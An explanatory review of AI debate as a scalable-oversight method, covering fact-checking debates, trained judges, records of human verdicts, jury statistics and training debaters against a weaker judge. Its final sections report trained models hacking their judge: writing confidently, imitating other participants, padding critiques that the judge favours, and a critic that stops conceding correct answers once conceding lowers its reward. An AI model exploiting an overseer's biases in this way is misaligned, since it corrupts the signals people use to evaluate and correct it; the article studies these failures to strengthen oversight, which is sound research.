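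In DebateCV, one debater argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false. After each round, a judge called the moderator summarises the arguments and decides whether another round would add anything. When the debate ends, the moderator chooses one of AVeriTeC's four labels and writes a justification. The moderator sees the same evidence as the debaters, unlike the judges in the story experiments. DebateCV therefore tests whether debate helps a model read evidence more carefully, which is only part of what scalable oversight requires.

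Untrained moderators often failed to pick a winner. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, as moderator, the system wrongly returned "conflicting evidence" for 26.2% of the claims that had another label, and "not enough evidence" for 9.4%. These rates were about twice those of the same model reading the evidence alone (12.6% and 4.5%). He and colleagues suspected conformity bias, meaning that the moderator tended to agree with both debaters. The debate format may also contribute. Each debater makes the best case it can from the same evidence, so almost any claim will look disputed to a reader who doesn't notice that one case is much weaker.

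The errors also became more common in longer debates. That may be because difficult claims take longer to debate, or because language models tend to lose track in long conversations.

The researchers found no collection of fact-checking debates with expert verdicts to train on, so they developed a method called Debate-SFT to make one (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). It has three stages:

1. Synthetic debates: the untrained system debates all 3,068 claims in AVeriTeC's training set, using evidence that people collected, and gives its verdicts.
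2. Error correction: the untrained moderator was wrong on 936 claims, or 31%. For each of these, GPT-4o sees the debate and the correct label and writes a justification that leads from one to the other.
3. Fine-tuning: the moderator learns to produce the correct label and justification from each debate. For the 2,132 claims it got right the first time, it learns from its own justification.

The judge model's training target is the correct answer, and no human credences are used. The error correction stage is a little risky, because a model that has been given the verdict can write a plausible justification even if the debate contains no good reason for it. Human raters found that the corrected justifications did reflect the debates, which is somewhat reassuring.

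An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, had an additional preference stage. In that stage, the moderator learned to prefer the corrected answer over its own mistaken one. This version includes the most informative comparison of the parts. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| System | Model giving the verdict | Evidence collected by people | Evidence retrieved by software | No evidence |
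|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, prompted | GPT-4o | 64.2 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| One model, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4 | 45.6 | 25.8 |
| One model, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| Two models cooperating, prompted | GPT-4o | 75.2 | 57.0 | 40.6 |
| Debate, prompted moderator | GPT-4o | 75.8 | 57.4 | 41.6 |
| Debate, prompted moderator | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 53.4 | 46.0 |
| Debate, fine-tuned moderator | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.8 |
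| Debate, fine-tuned moderator with preference stage | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4 | 72.0 | 65.0 |

With retrieved evidence, the small trained moderator was 14.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o as a prompted moderator. But most of the gain from training came from learning from labelled claims, which doesn't require a debate. Fine-tuning the small model without debates raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 70.2%. The full debate system was only 1.8 points better than that, and without the preference stage it was 3 points worse.

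The figures are consistent with a set of 500 claims, so a gain of 1.8 points would be 9 claims. He and colleagues found the gain statistically significant in a test using at least five repeated runs. By the rule of thumb applied to the COVID-19 study, a 9-claim gain in one run would be significant only if the two systems disagreed on at most about 20 claims, which seems unlikely for separately trained models. The 2026 conference version drops the preference stage and trains directly on the corrected examples. He and colleagues reported that it beat the best earlier systems by 2.6 to 5.8 points, depending on the evidence.

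Using a larger model can matter more than adding a debate. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that HerO, a system without debate, reached 75.2% accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The conference version of DebateCV, whose moderator had 8 billion parameters, reached 72.8% with retrieved evidence. The difference in model size makes this an unfair comparison of methods, but it is still useful to a developer choosing a fact-checker. The debates cost about 2 cents a claim, compared with 0.6 cents for a single prompted model.

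Training nearly eliminated the unwarranted neutral verdicts. The moderator now wrongly returned "conflicting evidence" for 1.5% of claims and "not enough evidence" for 2.0%. These rates don't measure whether it still identifies unsettled claims, because a moderator that never gave a neutral verdict would have rates of zero. A neutral verdict was correct, for example, for the claim that the premier of the Australian state of Victoria had sold water rights to China. A single model and a vote of three models both called the claim false. The untrained moderator found that neither side had concrete evidence of a sale and correctly answered "not enough evidence". A judge used for factuality assessment must keep this ability after training, so its accuracy on each label matters as well as its total accuracy.

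He and colleagues also had human experts rate the written justifications. The experts rated DebateCV's justifications higher than those of previous systems, and found that the debaters argued from evidence and kept to their assigned sides. Good justifications help readers understand why a claim got its verdict, but a well-argued one can still support a wrong verdict.

### Fact-checking debates with a prompted judge

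Other fact-checking systems use debates without training the judge. In *Debate-to-Detect*, Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) had GPT-4o act out a formal debate with opening statements, rebuttals, a free exchange and closing statements. The judging stage then scores each claim on factuality, source reliability, reasoning quality, clarity and ethics. The system did significantly better than the comparison methods on two collections of fake news. Its designers chose the criteria, whereas a trained judge learns from the labels which features of a debate go with true claims. Clarity and ethics seem like odd criteria for judging whether a claim is true, since a false claim can be clear.

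*Beyond Detection* (2025) describes ED2D, a system that adds a step to retrieve outside evidence for the debaters. ED2D beat the alternatives on three real-world datasets. In a controlled study, its explanations were as persuasive to readers as fact-checks written by experts, but they could also persuade people when the verdict was wrong. Experts' praise for DebateCV's justifications therefore doesn't establish that its verdicts are correct.

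ED2D allows only true and false verdicts, so its results can't show the drift towards neutral ones. He et al. argue that having only two verdicts makes the task unrealistically simple. A prompted judge that looks accurate with two labels may do much worse when "not enough evidence" is an option. However, prompting needs no labelled debates, and developers can switch to a better model as soon as one is released, whereas a trained judge would need retraining.

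### What has the judge learned?

A trained judge could become more accurate in at least three ways. It could get better at weighing arguments, which is what scalable oversight needs. It could learn to recognise the style of debaters defending the correct answer. Or it could get better at recalling facts or guessing the most common label, while paying little attention to the debate. All three raise accuracy on familiar claims, but only weighing arguments is likely to help with claims that nobody knows to be true or false.

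Three tests would separate these explanations. The table gives the result to expect from a judge that relied entirely on one of them:

| Test | Weighs arguments | Recognises style | Recalls facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the debate | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Shuffle speeches between claims, but keep honest speeches on the correct side | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy stays the same |
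| Use debaters with an unfamiliar style | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |

Anthropic ran a version of the first test with a judge that saw no arguments. That judge didn't improve, which is evidence that the other judge's gain didn't come from recall. But it was right about 67% of the time without having read the stories, so it must have been able to infer the correct answer from the questions or the answer options fairly often.

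Recall is a bigger concern with real claims, because many of them were in the news before the model's training ended. In *ClaimCheck*, GPT-4o chose the right one of four labels for 53.2% of the development claims without any evidence. DebateCV's moderator also seems to have learned something besides weighing evidence. The preference stage improved accuracy by 2.2 points with the best evidence, 4.8 with retrieved evidence, and 18.2 with none. If the moderator had mainly learned to weigh evidence, the improvement should have been smallest when there was none. The debaters could still argue from memory without evidence, so the moderator may have become better at judging those arguments. But it may also have learned that fact-checkers reject most of the claims they investigate, or stopped giving neutral verdicts.

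Wang and colleagues compared verdicts with and without a debate more directly. They measured the misled rate, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the judge reads a misleading argument. For example, a judge that gets 80 videos right on its own, then gets 8 of them wrong after reading misleading arguments, has a misled rate of 10%. ScamCourt's judge was misled less often than the alternatives. However, a judge that ignored every argument would have a misled rate of zero, so researchers also need to measure how many wrong verdicts become right after a good argument.

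Nobody seems to have published the test with shuffled speeches. In the nearest evidence, from Arnesen and colleagues, the trained judge was as accurate after one round of speeches as after two. It therefore got little or nothing from the replies, much like the untrained judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The trained judge could still have been weighing the opening arguments or responding to their style.

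Both DebateCV and the NYU judge did fairly well with new debaters. When He and colleagues replaced the models that argued in DebateCV, accuracy with retrieved evidence stayed between 71.8% and 72.8%. Training the NYU judge on debates by people and GPT-4 models also made it better at judging debates by Llama and Mixtral models that it had never seen. But the new debaters may have sounded much like the old ones, because the researchers had trained the Llama and Mixtral models to imitate the same human and GPT-4 debaters, and all of DebateCV's debaters followed the same instructions.

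An adviser's style seems to affect how people and models judge its answers. In a study by Michael and colleagues, people advised by GPT-4 alone were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, apparently because its lies were clumsy. A judge trained on those conversations could learn to spot clumsy lying, which would be less useful against a better liar. The NYU judge may have had a related problem. It had learned to be neutral towards lone advisers, but when it was paired with a Llama adviser that was still early in training, it accepted the adviser's answer only 36% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the judge was reacting to weaker arguments or to an unfamiliar speaker.

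Developers could separate the effect of style from that of evidence by having another model rewrite every speech in the same plain style, leaving the evidence and quotations unchanged. Any drop in the judge's accuracy would roughly measure how much it had relied on style.

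## Why are records of human debates and verdicts needed?

DebateCV trained its judge only on claims that fact-checkers had already investigated. For claims that haven't been investigated, a developer can ask people to read a debate and decide whether the claim is true. A human debate trace is a record of a debate in which the debaters, the judge or both were people. A complete trace contains the speeches, the evidence, the verdict and the judge's reasons.

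Developers also need these records to test judge models meant to stand in for people. In an online discussion, a Google DeepMind researcher said the company's debate team was training language models as judges mainly because this made research faster than using people. The team still expected to use human judges when aligning a real model. The researcher didn't rule out using model judges then, but wanted much more validation of them first. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe later DeepMind research on debate training that also used a language model as the judge.

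Machine judges and people fail in different ways. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about general-knowledge questions, six of which were ambiguous. Only one of these 12 wrong verdicts came from faulty logic.

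Human judges in the NYU experiments gave wrong verdicts in 24 of the 154 debates between people. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had missed a clear argument in nine of these, and that a false intuition had misled the judge in seven. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues similarly found that inattention contributed to wrong verdicts after debates roughly 12 times as often as an invalid leap of logic. The tasks were different, which probably explains part of the contrast. But a developer who studied only the judge model's errors might work on its logic and never learn that people overlook important evidence.

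Checking how well a model agrees with people requires more than one human verdict per debate, because people also disagree with one another. When GPT-4o imitated the judges in the COVID-19 study, it matched the person's verdict in 66.1% of cases. By comparison, two people who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would give the same verdict in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. We can't tell from the study how often its judges would have agreed with one another, because they could question the debaters, so each session went differently.

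The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. Researchers still have to find out which problems those are. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that alignment training depends on human judgments at every stage, but that researchers have hardly examined those judgments. They call for research on five bottlenecks, and records of factual debates could help measure at least three of them: bias, limited attention and limited expertise.

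### What a useful record contains

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues propose a format with three linked parts in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a short paper from Brown University.

The first part of the record is the dialogue, which includes every speech in order, with the speaker, their role and the stage of the debate. If the debaters are language models, the record should also name the models and include their prompts.

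The second part is the evidence. Each item needs a source, a date, an excerpt, and a link to the debate where it appeared. In formal competitions, debaters must produce a source if an opponent asks, but Liu and colleagues want the sources whether or not anyone asks. They also recommend giving human and model debaters the same fixed set of evidence, because a model that can search the internet has a large advantage over a person.

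The third part is the verdict, with the judge's reasons in their own words. Judges should decide only on the evidence presented, but the record should include their expertise so that researchers can check whether it affected the verdict.

Records that link transcripts, evidence and verdicts to judges' reasons let researchers study why a judge decided as they did. For example, researchers with only transcripts and winners might find that first speakers win more often. To find out whether the cause is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received, they would also need to know when each piece of evidence appeared and whether judges mentioned it in their reasons.

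The blueprint asks the judge to name a winner. For factuality assessment, the record also needs the judge's credence before and after the debate, and the ground truth. The antibody debate from the COVID-19 study would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Most patients who recover from the coronavirus make antibodies |
| Debaters | Two copies of GPT-4o; the researchers assigned the sides |
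| Judge | A paid participant, with survey answers about the virus's origin, vaccines and masks |
| Credence before | 0.39 (verdict "false", confidence 61) |
| Round 1, Debater A (for) | Nearly everyone infected developed antibodies, and bone marrow cells could make them for decades. Evidence: newspaper report, bone marrow study |
| Round 1, Debater B (against) | Some patients had no detectable antibodies, and antibodies don't guarantee immunity. Evidence: patient study, World Health Organization warning |
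| Judge's question | Is the part about decades accurate? |
| Round 2, Debater A | B's own study found raised antibody levels in 94% of patients. Evidence: the same patient study |
| Round 2, Debater B | Antibody levels halved every 73 days. Evidence: a second patient study |
| Round 3 | Closing arguments from both sides |
| Credence after | 0.85 (verdict "true", confidence 85) |
| Reasons | A was convincing, and it makes sense for recovering patients to build up antibodies |
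| Ground truth | True, from a dataset whose compilers checked claims against journal articles |

The judge's reasons are the weakest entry in this record because they don't mention any evidence. A model trained on the record could learn that the judge's credence rose by 0.46, but not which speech raised it. Recording a credence after each round would help by showing whether the judge changed their mind before or after A used B's study against B. The NYU software collected one on every judge's turn.

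Judges' reasons can help show which verdicts are more likely to be right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story, and 242 of them explained their choice. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. The study used only four stories, so the physical evidence may have been strongest in the easier ones. Still, a developer with records of both verdicts and reasons could test whether verdicts that cite certain kinds of evidence deserve more weight in training.

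### Existing datasets

Most older debate datasets contain only one or two of the three parts (debate, evidence and verdict). Liu and colleagues classify the collections of Zhang and colleagues (2016) and Tiwari and colleagues (2025) as including speeches and outcomes but not evidence. Abbott and colleagues (2016) collected arguments from social media with their evidence, but without verdicts. Ruiz-Dolz and Iranzo-Sánchez (2024) provide only dialogue, and Roush and colleagues (2024) only evidence. Greschner and colleagues (2025) provide evidence and judgments, but no debate.

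A judge model trained on speeches and outcomes alone can learn which speeches win, but not whether the winner quoted a source accurately. Also, many formal debates are about policies or values, so there is no correct answer to compare with the verdict.

Experiments on AI debate have produced more complete records, and the researchers have published the data from all four of these:

| Study | Subject | Debaters | Human verdicts | Evidence | Confidence recorded | Reasons |
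|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Science fiction stories | People or GPT-4 | 413 | Quotations from the story | On every judge's turn | Comments during the session and a survey afterwards |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 896 | Web sources, some of them misinformation | Before and after | Comments in every round and a final explanation |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 507 | No sources supplied | Before and after | None reported |
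| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | Language models | 369 | Facts from the story | Afterwards | Optional |

The COVID-19 records are the most useful of the four for factuality assessment because they combine real claims, cited sources and written reasons. However, a single model generated all their arguments. The NYU records are the only ones with human debaters, but they are about fiction, so none of the four contains skilled people arguing about real claims.

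The detective-story study is better for measuring how much people disagree because several people judged each debate. The plan was for 20 people to judge each of four debates and five to judge each of the other 64. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a page about the Brown group's wider project, gives September 2026 as the target for a full dataset and a model of how people decide.

### Two rounds of experiments with human debaters

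Before language models could argue well, researchers had people write the arguments. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested debates on QuALITY, a set of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts. The judges could look at the full text for 90 seconds. Some debates had only an opening argument from each side, and others added one round of replies. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

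Michael and colleagues suspected that these judges could learn as much by skimming the text as by reading the arguments. The stories in their own experiment averaged 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 375 words in 90 seconds, almost 8% of such a story, whereas the debaters in the NYU experiment quoted an average of 3.5% of the story over a whole debate. Short debates also let a debater make a false claim in the last speech, knowing that the opponent can't answer it.

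For the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the stories from the judges, let the judges question the debaters, and removed the limit on the number of rounds. They recruited 19 people as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

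The debates used questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. Each speech could have up to 750 characters of argument, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judges had almost no idea of the answer beforehand. In 91% of debates, their initial credence was between 45% and 55%.

The experiment ran from February to August 2023 and produced 413 sessions:

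| Format | Sessions | Right | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, the advantage of debate over consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also introduced the formats at different times, adding consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, when judges had more practice. That practice should have helped judges in consultancies, but the advisers had also had more time to learn how to mislead.

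Judging from the debaters' ratings of how defensible the official answers were, even a perfect judge would probably have reached only about 92.5% accuracy. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, while the others were right in about 94 of 118, or 80%. A judge model trained on these records would therefore learn from a small group of people, some of whom were much better at judging than others.

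The later experiment succeeded where the earlier ones failed, but so much changed between them that it is hard to know why. Longer debates may not be the main reason, since the average debate between people lasted fewer than three rounds. Hiding the story gave the judges much more reason to rely on the debaters. The NYU group released its debate software and a version of the data for training models.

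### What human verdicts cost

The 448 debates in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each, or 82 hours of judging in total. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid their judges, this would cost about $1,480, or $3.30 a verdict, not counting the recruitment website's fees. Rahman and colleagues also had to survey 650 people to find their 68 judges.

Collecting one human verdict on each of the 3,068 claims in AVeriTeC's training set would take about 560 hours and cost about $10,000, and collecting five on each would cost about $51,000. A large AI company could afford this, but some university groups could not. Generating the debates would cost only about $60 at DebateCV's rate of 2 cents each.

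Using human debaters adds much more time. Each NYU debater needed about 20 minutes just to read a story, unless they had already debated another question about it. Someone preparing to argue about a real medical claim might need hours. The NYU project took almost a year from its first pilots to its final results.

Judges are also hard to reuse. Michael and colleagues at NYU let each participant judge only one question about a story, because reading one debate reveals part of the story. Real claims raise the same problem, since someone who judges ten debates about vaccines learns about vaccines. The group listed this as an unsolved problem for large-scale collection, which needs a steady supply of new judges or unfamiliar subjects.

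These costs have already led some researchers to use models instead. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a study of overconfidence in language models, says it was impractical to collect several human verdicts on each of its 60 debates between different models. The researchers tried a jury of AI judges, which was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and they didn't rely on it for their main findings. Paying three people $18 an hour to spend 15 minutes on each debate would have cost $810, but the researchers would have preferred expert judges, who usually cost more.

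### Learning people's mistakes

After the COVID-19 debates, people gave the wrong verdict in 134 of 448 cases. A judge model trained to copy those verdicts would have the wrong target in 30% of its training records. The harm depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time on every kind of claim, and their mistakes are random. With enough records, a model trained to predict their verdicts would give the correct side a credence of 0.7 every time. It would be underconfident but would always favour the right answer, so it would be more accurate than the people it learned from.

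Now suppose that 80 claims out of 100 are ordinary and the other 20 involve a common misconception. People are right 80% of the time on the ordinary claims and 30% of the time on the rest, so they are still right 70% of the time overall. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would side with the majority on every claim, so it would be right on all 80 ordinary claims and wrong on the other 20. Its accuracy would be 80%, better than the average person's, but a debater who discovered the misconception could exploit it every time.

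In this example, two people would agree with each other on 66% of the claims, and the model would agree with a person on 78%. A model can therefore agree with people often and still have a serious weakness, which we could find only by checking its verdicts against ground truth.

Some mistakes depend more on the arguments than on the subject. In the detective-story experiment, which had 369 participants, an argument's style could shift verdicts towards whichever side used it. A model trained on those verdicts could learn to reward the same style.

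Good records would let developers reduce the influence of some bad training examples. In the NYU experiment, the judge stopped after a single round in six of the 24 debates with wrong verdicts. A developer could give single-round verdicts less weight without knowing the correct answer. That might also reduce the weight of good verdicts on easy questions, so developers would have to test it.

### When a jury helps

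Collecting several verdicts on each claim removes random mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the probability that at least three are right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

As more judges are added, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each judge is usually right, but almost certain to be wrong if each is usually wrong. This result goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet.

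The example with 20 misconceptions shows how much this matters. The second column of the table assumes that judges are right 70% of the time on every claim, and the last three use the mixed set:

| Judges | Same accuracy on every claim | Mixed set: ordinary claims | Mixed set: misconceptions | Mixed set: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | almost 100% | 2% | 80% |

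On the mixed set, going from 5 judges to 25 raises accuracy by less than two percentage points, and it would stay close to 80% with still more judges.

*SLMJury* gives a formula for this effect. The study measured model judges, but the formula applies to people too. Suppose each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance in the share of judges who are wrong is

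ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

A correlation (ρ) of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means all the judges make the same mistakes. In the mixed set, ρ is about 0.19. Five judges are then equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.19) = 2.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only about five. A developer needs several verdicts on each debate to estimate ρ for real judges.

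Juries may also protect against judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the danger.

The ten-level tree of claims gives an idea of how large a jury might have to be. If a single judge is wrong about 10% of the leaves, Bob, the dishonest opponent of a true claim, can win at about 102 of them. A majority vote of three judges with independent errors reduces this to about 29, and five judges to 9. With nine judges, the expected number falls below one. But if the judges share a misconception that affects ten leaves, Bob can still aim for those ten, however large the jury is.

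Carro and colleagues tested diverse juries of language models. They gave some judges true general beliefs and others false ones, then let them discuss their verdicts. In juries of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the jurors came from five different models and had different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This supports the case for diversity, although the evidence comes from discussions between models, and the jury argument is also about voting.

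### A debate that allows for human error

Another approach is to design the debate to tolerate people being wrong about some questions. Irving proposed a way to do this in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumed that people give wrong answers to at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob can choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her claim survives every set of errors Bob could introduce.

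Suppose a claim is true if most of 12 studies support it, and people judge that nine do. If Bob overturns two of those judgments, seven studies still support the claim, which is a majority, so Alice wins. But if the claim depended on a chain of 12 steps, Bob would need to overturn only one to win. Like prover-estimator debate, the method suits claims that have several independent sources of support.

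It is hard to decide which questions count towards the share. If people get at most 1% of a million ordinary questions wrong, Bob can change 10,000 answers, which is more than enough to overturn every answer in a single debate. Irving pointed out that trained debaters might ask people very unusual questions, most of which could fall within the small share that people get wrong, so good performance on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe.

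Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that come up in debates between trained models. They can observe those questions but would still have to assume or estimate how often people answer them wrongly.

Bob also has a practical problem, because he can't list all the answers he wants to change. In Irving's protocol, a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, says whether to reject the human answer to any given question. The protocol checks Cliff on a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy in advance, which Irving thought could be very hard.

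A reader asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers. One suggestion in reply was to have teams with more expertise and time check some of the answers. Another was to raise ε until the system could no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. The second method makes the system about as cautious as it can be while still doing useful work, which may not be cautious enough.

To estimate ε, researchers would need human answers to the small questions that decide debates, such as whether a study found antibodies in 94% of patients. Most verdicts in current datasets are about whole claims. The records would be much more useful for this kind of theory if they also included answers to the small questions and experts checked a sample of them.

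### Combining human and synthetic records

Records of human debates and verdicts are needed because a synthetic debate with an expert label contains no information about how people would judge it. Synthetic debates are cheap to produce and can cover any claim with a known label, and the developer can control the speaking order and the available evidence.

Human-written speeches are probably less valuable than they were in 2023, when Michael and colleagues found that 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. Their judges also rated GPT-4 much lower than people for responding to its opponent's arguments. Current models argue far better, so developers should probably spend most of their budget on human verdicts about debates between models. Some human debaters would still be useful for finding strategies that models don't try.

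Researchers have already tried some combinations of human and model debates and verdicts. DebateCV's judge was trained on synthetic debates without human verdicts, while the NYU judge was trained on human verdicts on debates by both people and models. The COVID-19 study also collected human verdicts on debates between models, but used them to evaluate debate, not to train a judge.

The 2023 NYU plan relies on a continuing supply of human verdicts to correct the AI judge. A cheaper version would train the judge mainly on synthetic debates with known labels, then use human verdicts to adjust its confidence and check its agreement with people. If the true agreement is about 66%, measuring it to within 3 percentage points would take around 960 verdicts. At the rates above, those verdicts would take 176 hours of judging and cost about $3,200. Collecting a second verdict on each debate would double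 the cost but also show how often people agree with one another.

A developer could find the best training mixture by keeping the number of records fixed and varying the share with human verdicts. The developer would test each version of the judge on the same new claims, including some that people often get wrong. If human verdicts improved calibration but made the judge worse on common misconceptions, the developer could use those verdicts only to adjust the judge's confidence.

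## Does the judge stay accurate when debaters are trained to win?

Human verdicts can correct a judge model's confidence only on debates similar to those people have read. If a developer then uses the judge's verdicts to reward debaters, the debates change because the debaters learn to produce whatever wins. A judge that was accurate on ordinary transcripts may be wrong about the new ones.

This is a form of reward hacking, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines as a model raising its reward in training while the true objective falls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

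J = r + B + ε

Here r is the reward the answer deserves, B is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. The noise averages out over many verdicts, so a model can raise its average score by giving better answers, which increases r, or by appealing to the judge's biases, which increases B. Appealing to the biases is called reward hacking, or judge hacking in a debate, where the score is the judge's verdict.

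An accuracy test on ordinary debates can easily miss how much a judge's accuracy will fall once debaters are trained to win. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of ordinary debates but only 50% of debates that contain some unusual kind of argument. If 1 debate in 200 contains such an argument, the judge's overall accuracy is 89.8%. If the debaters learn to use it in 9 debates out of 10, accuracy falls to 54%, although the judge hasn't changed. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges of mathematics answers. On hard problems, the model in training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run.

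### A stronger model under a weaker judge

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported the most direct test of whether debate prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with rewards from a smaller judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own, slightly more than the trained model could at the start, but the trained model soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

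The model being trained played both the generator, Alice, who wrote a solution, and the critic, Bob, who wrote a critique of it. Each role's reasoning was hidden from the judge and the opponent. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r, so each could gain only at the other's expense. For example, six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

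The baseline had the same generator and judge but no critic. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, which gave a rough ceiling on what a judge could achieve.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. This invented example has 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones:

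| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Judge's accuracy | 87% | 74% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Alice's reward rises by a third, although her solutions are no better. The judge's accuracy still looks respectable because most solutions are right. The correlation, like macro-F1, largely corrects for this imbalance, and it shows that the judge's verdicts have lost most of their value.

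In broad terms, without a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Her accuracy rose at first and then declined. She learned to write confidently and to include text that imitated the other participants. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's correlation stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy rose more slowly but stayed at its peak.

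### How much of the gap did debate close?

Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.74% with debate, 72.63% without a critic, and 77.30% with the correct answers as rewards. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The 45% is a rough figure. Putting the lower end of the 95% interval for debate, 73.69%, into the formula gives 23%. The researchers also note that their method treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The debate figure combines four training runs and the baseline combines three, but the ceiling comes from only one.

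Two percentage points is a small gain for training that takes more resources. The stability matters more in practice, because the researchers needed the correct answers to find each peak. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop, and could easily train the baseline model past its best version.

Some of the stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so hacking had less chance to develop in the same number of steps. However, preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, so the researchers concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

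### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. The judge was biased towards long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique ran over. Training stayed stable under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

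Even with a word limit, Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes. Her solution has to withstand whichever objection he chooses. In their post about the research, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say this is partly how debate should work, since it holds Alice to a very high standard of proof. But the limit could stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. In a debate about a factual claim, 150 words might be enough to point out that a study was small, but probably not to explain how the researchers recruited patients, why that biased the result, and which better study disagrees.

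Telling the critic, Bob, to be honest didn't make the limit unnecessary. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding lowered his reward. A second set of instructions, to argue against Alice as strongly as possible, led to the same behaviour.

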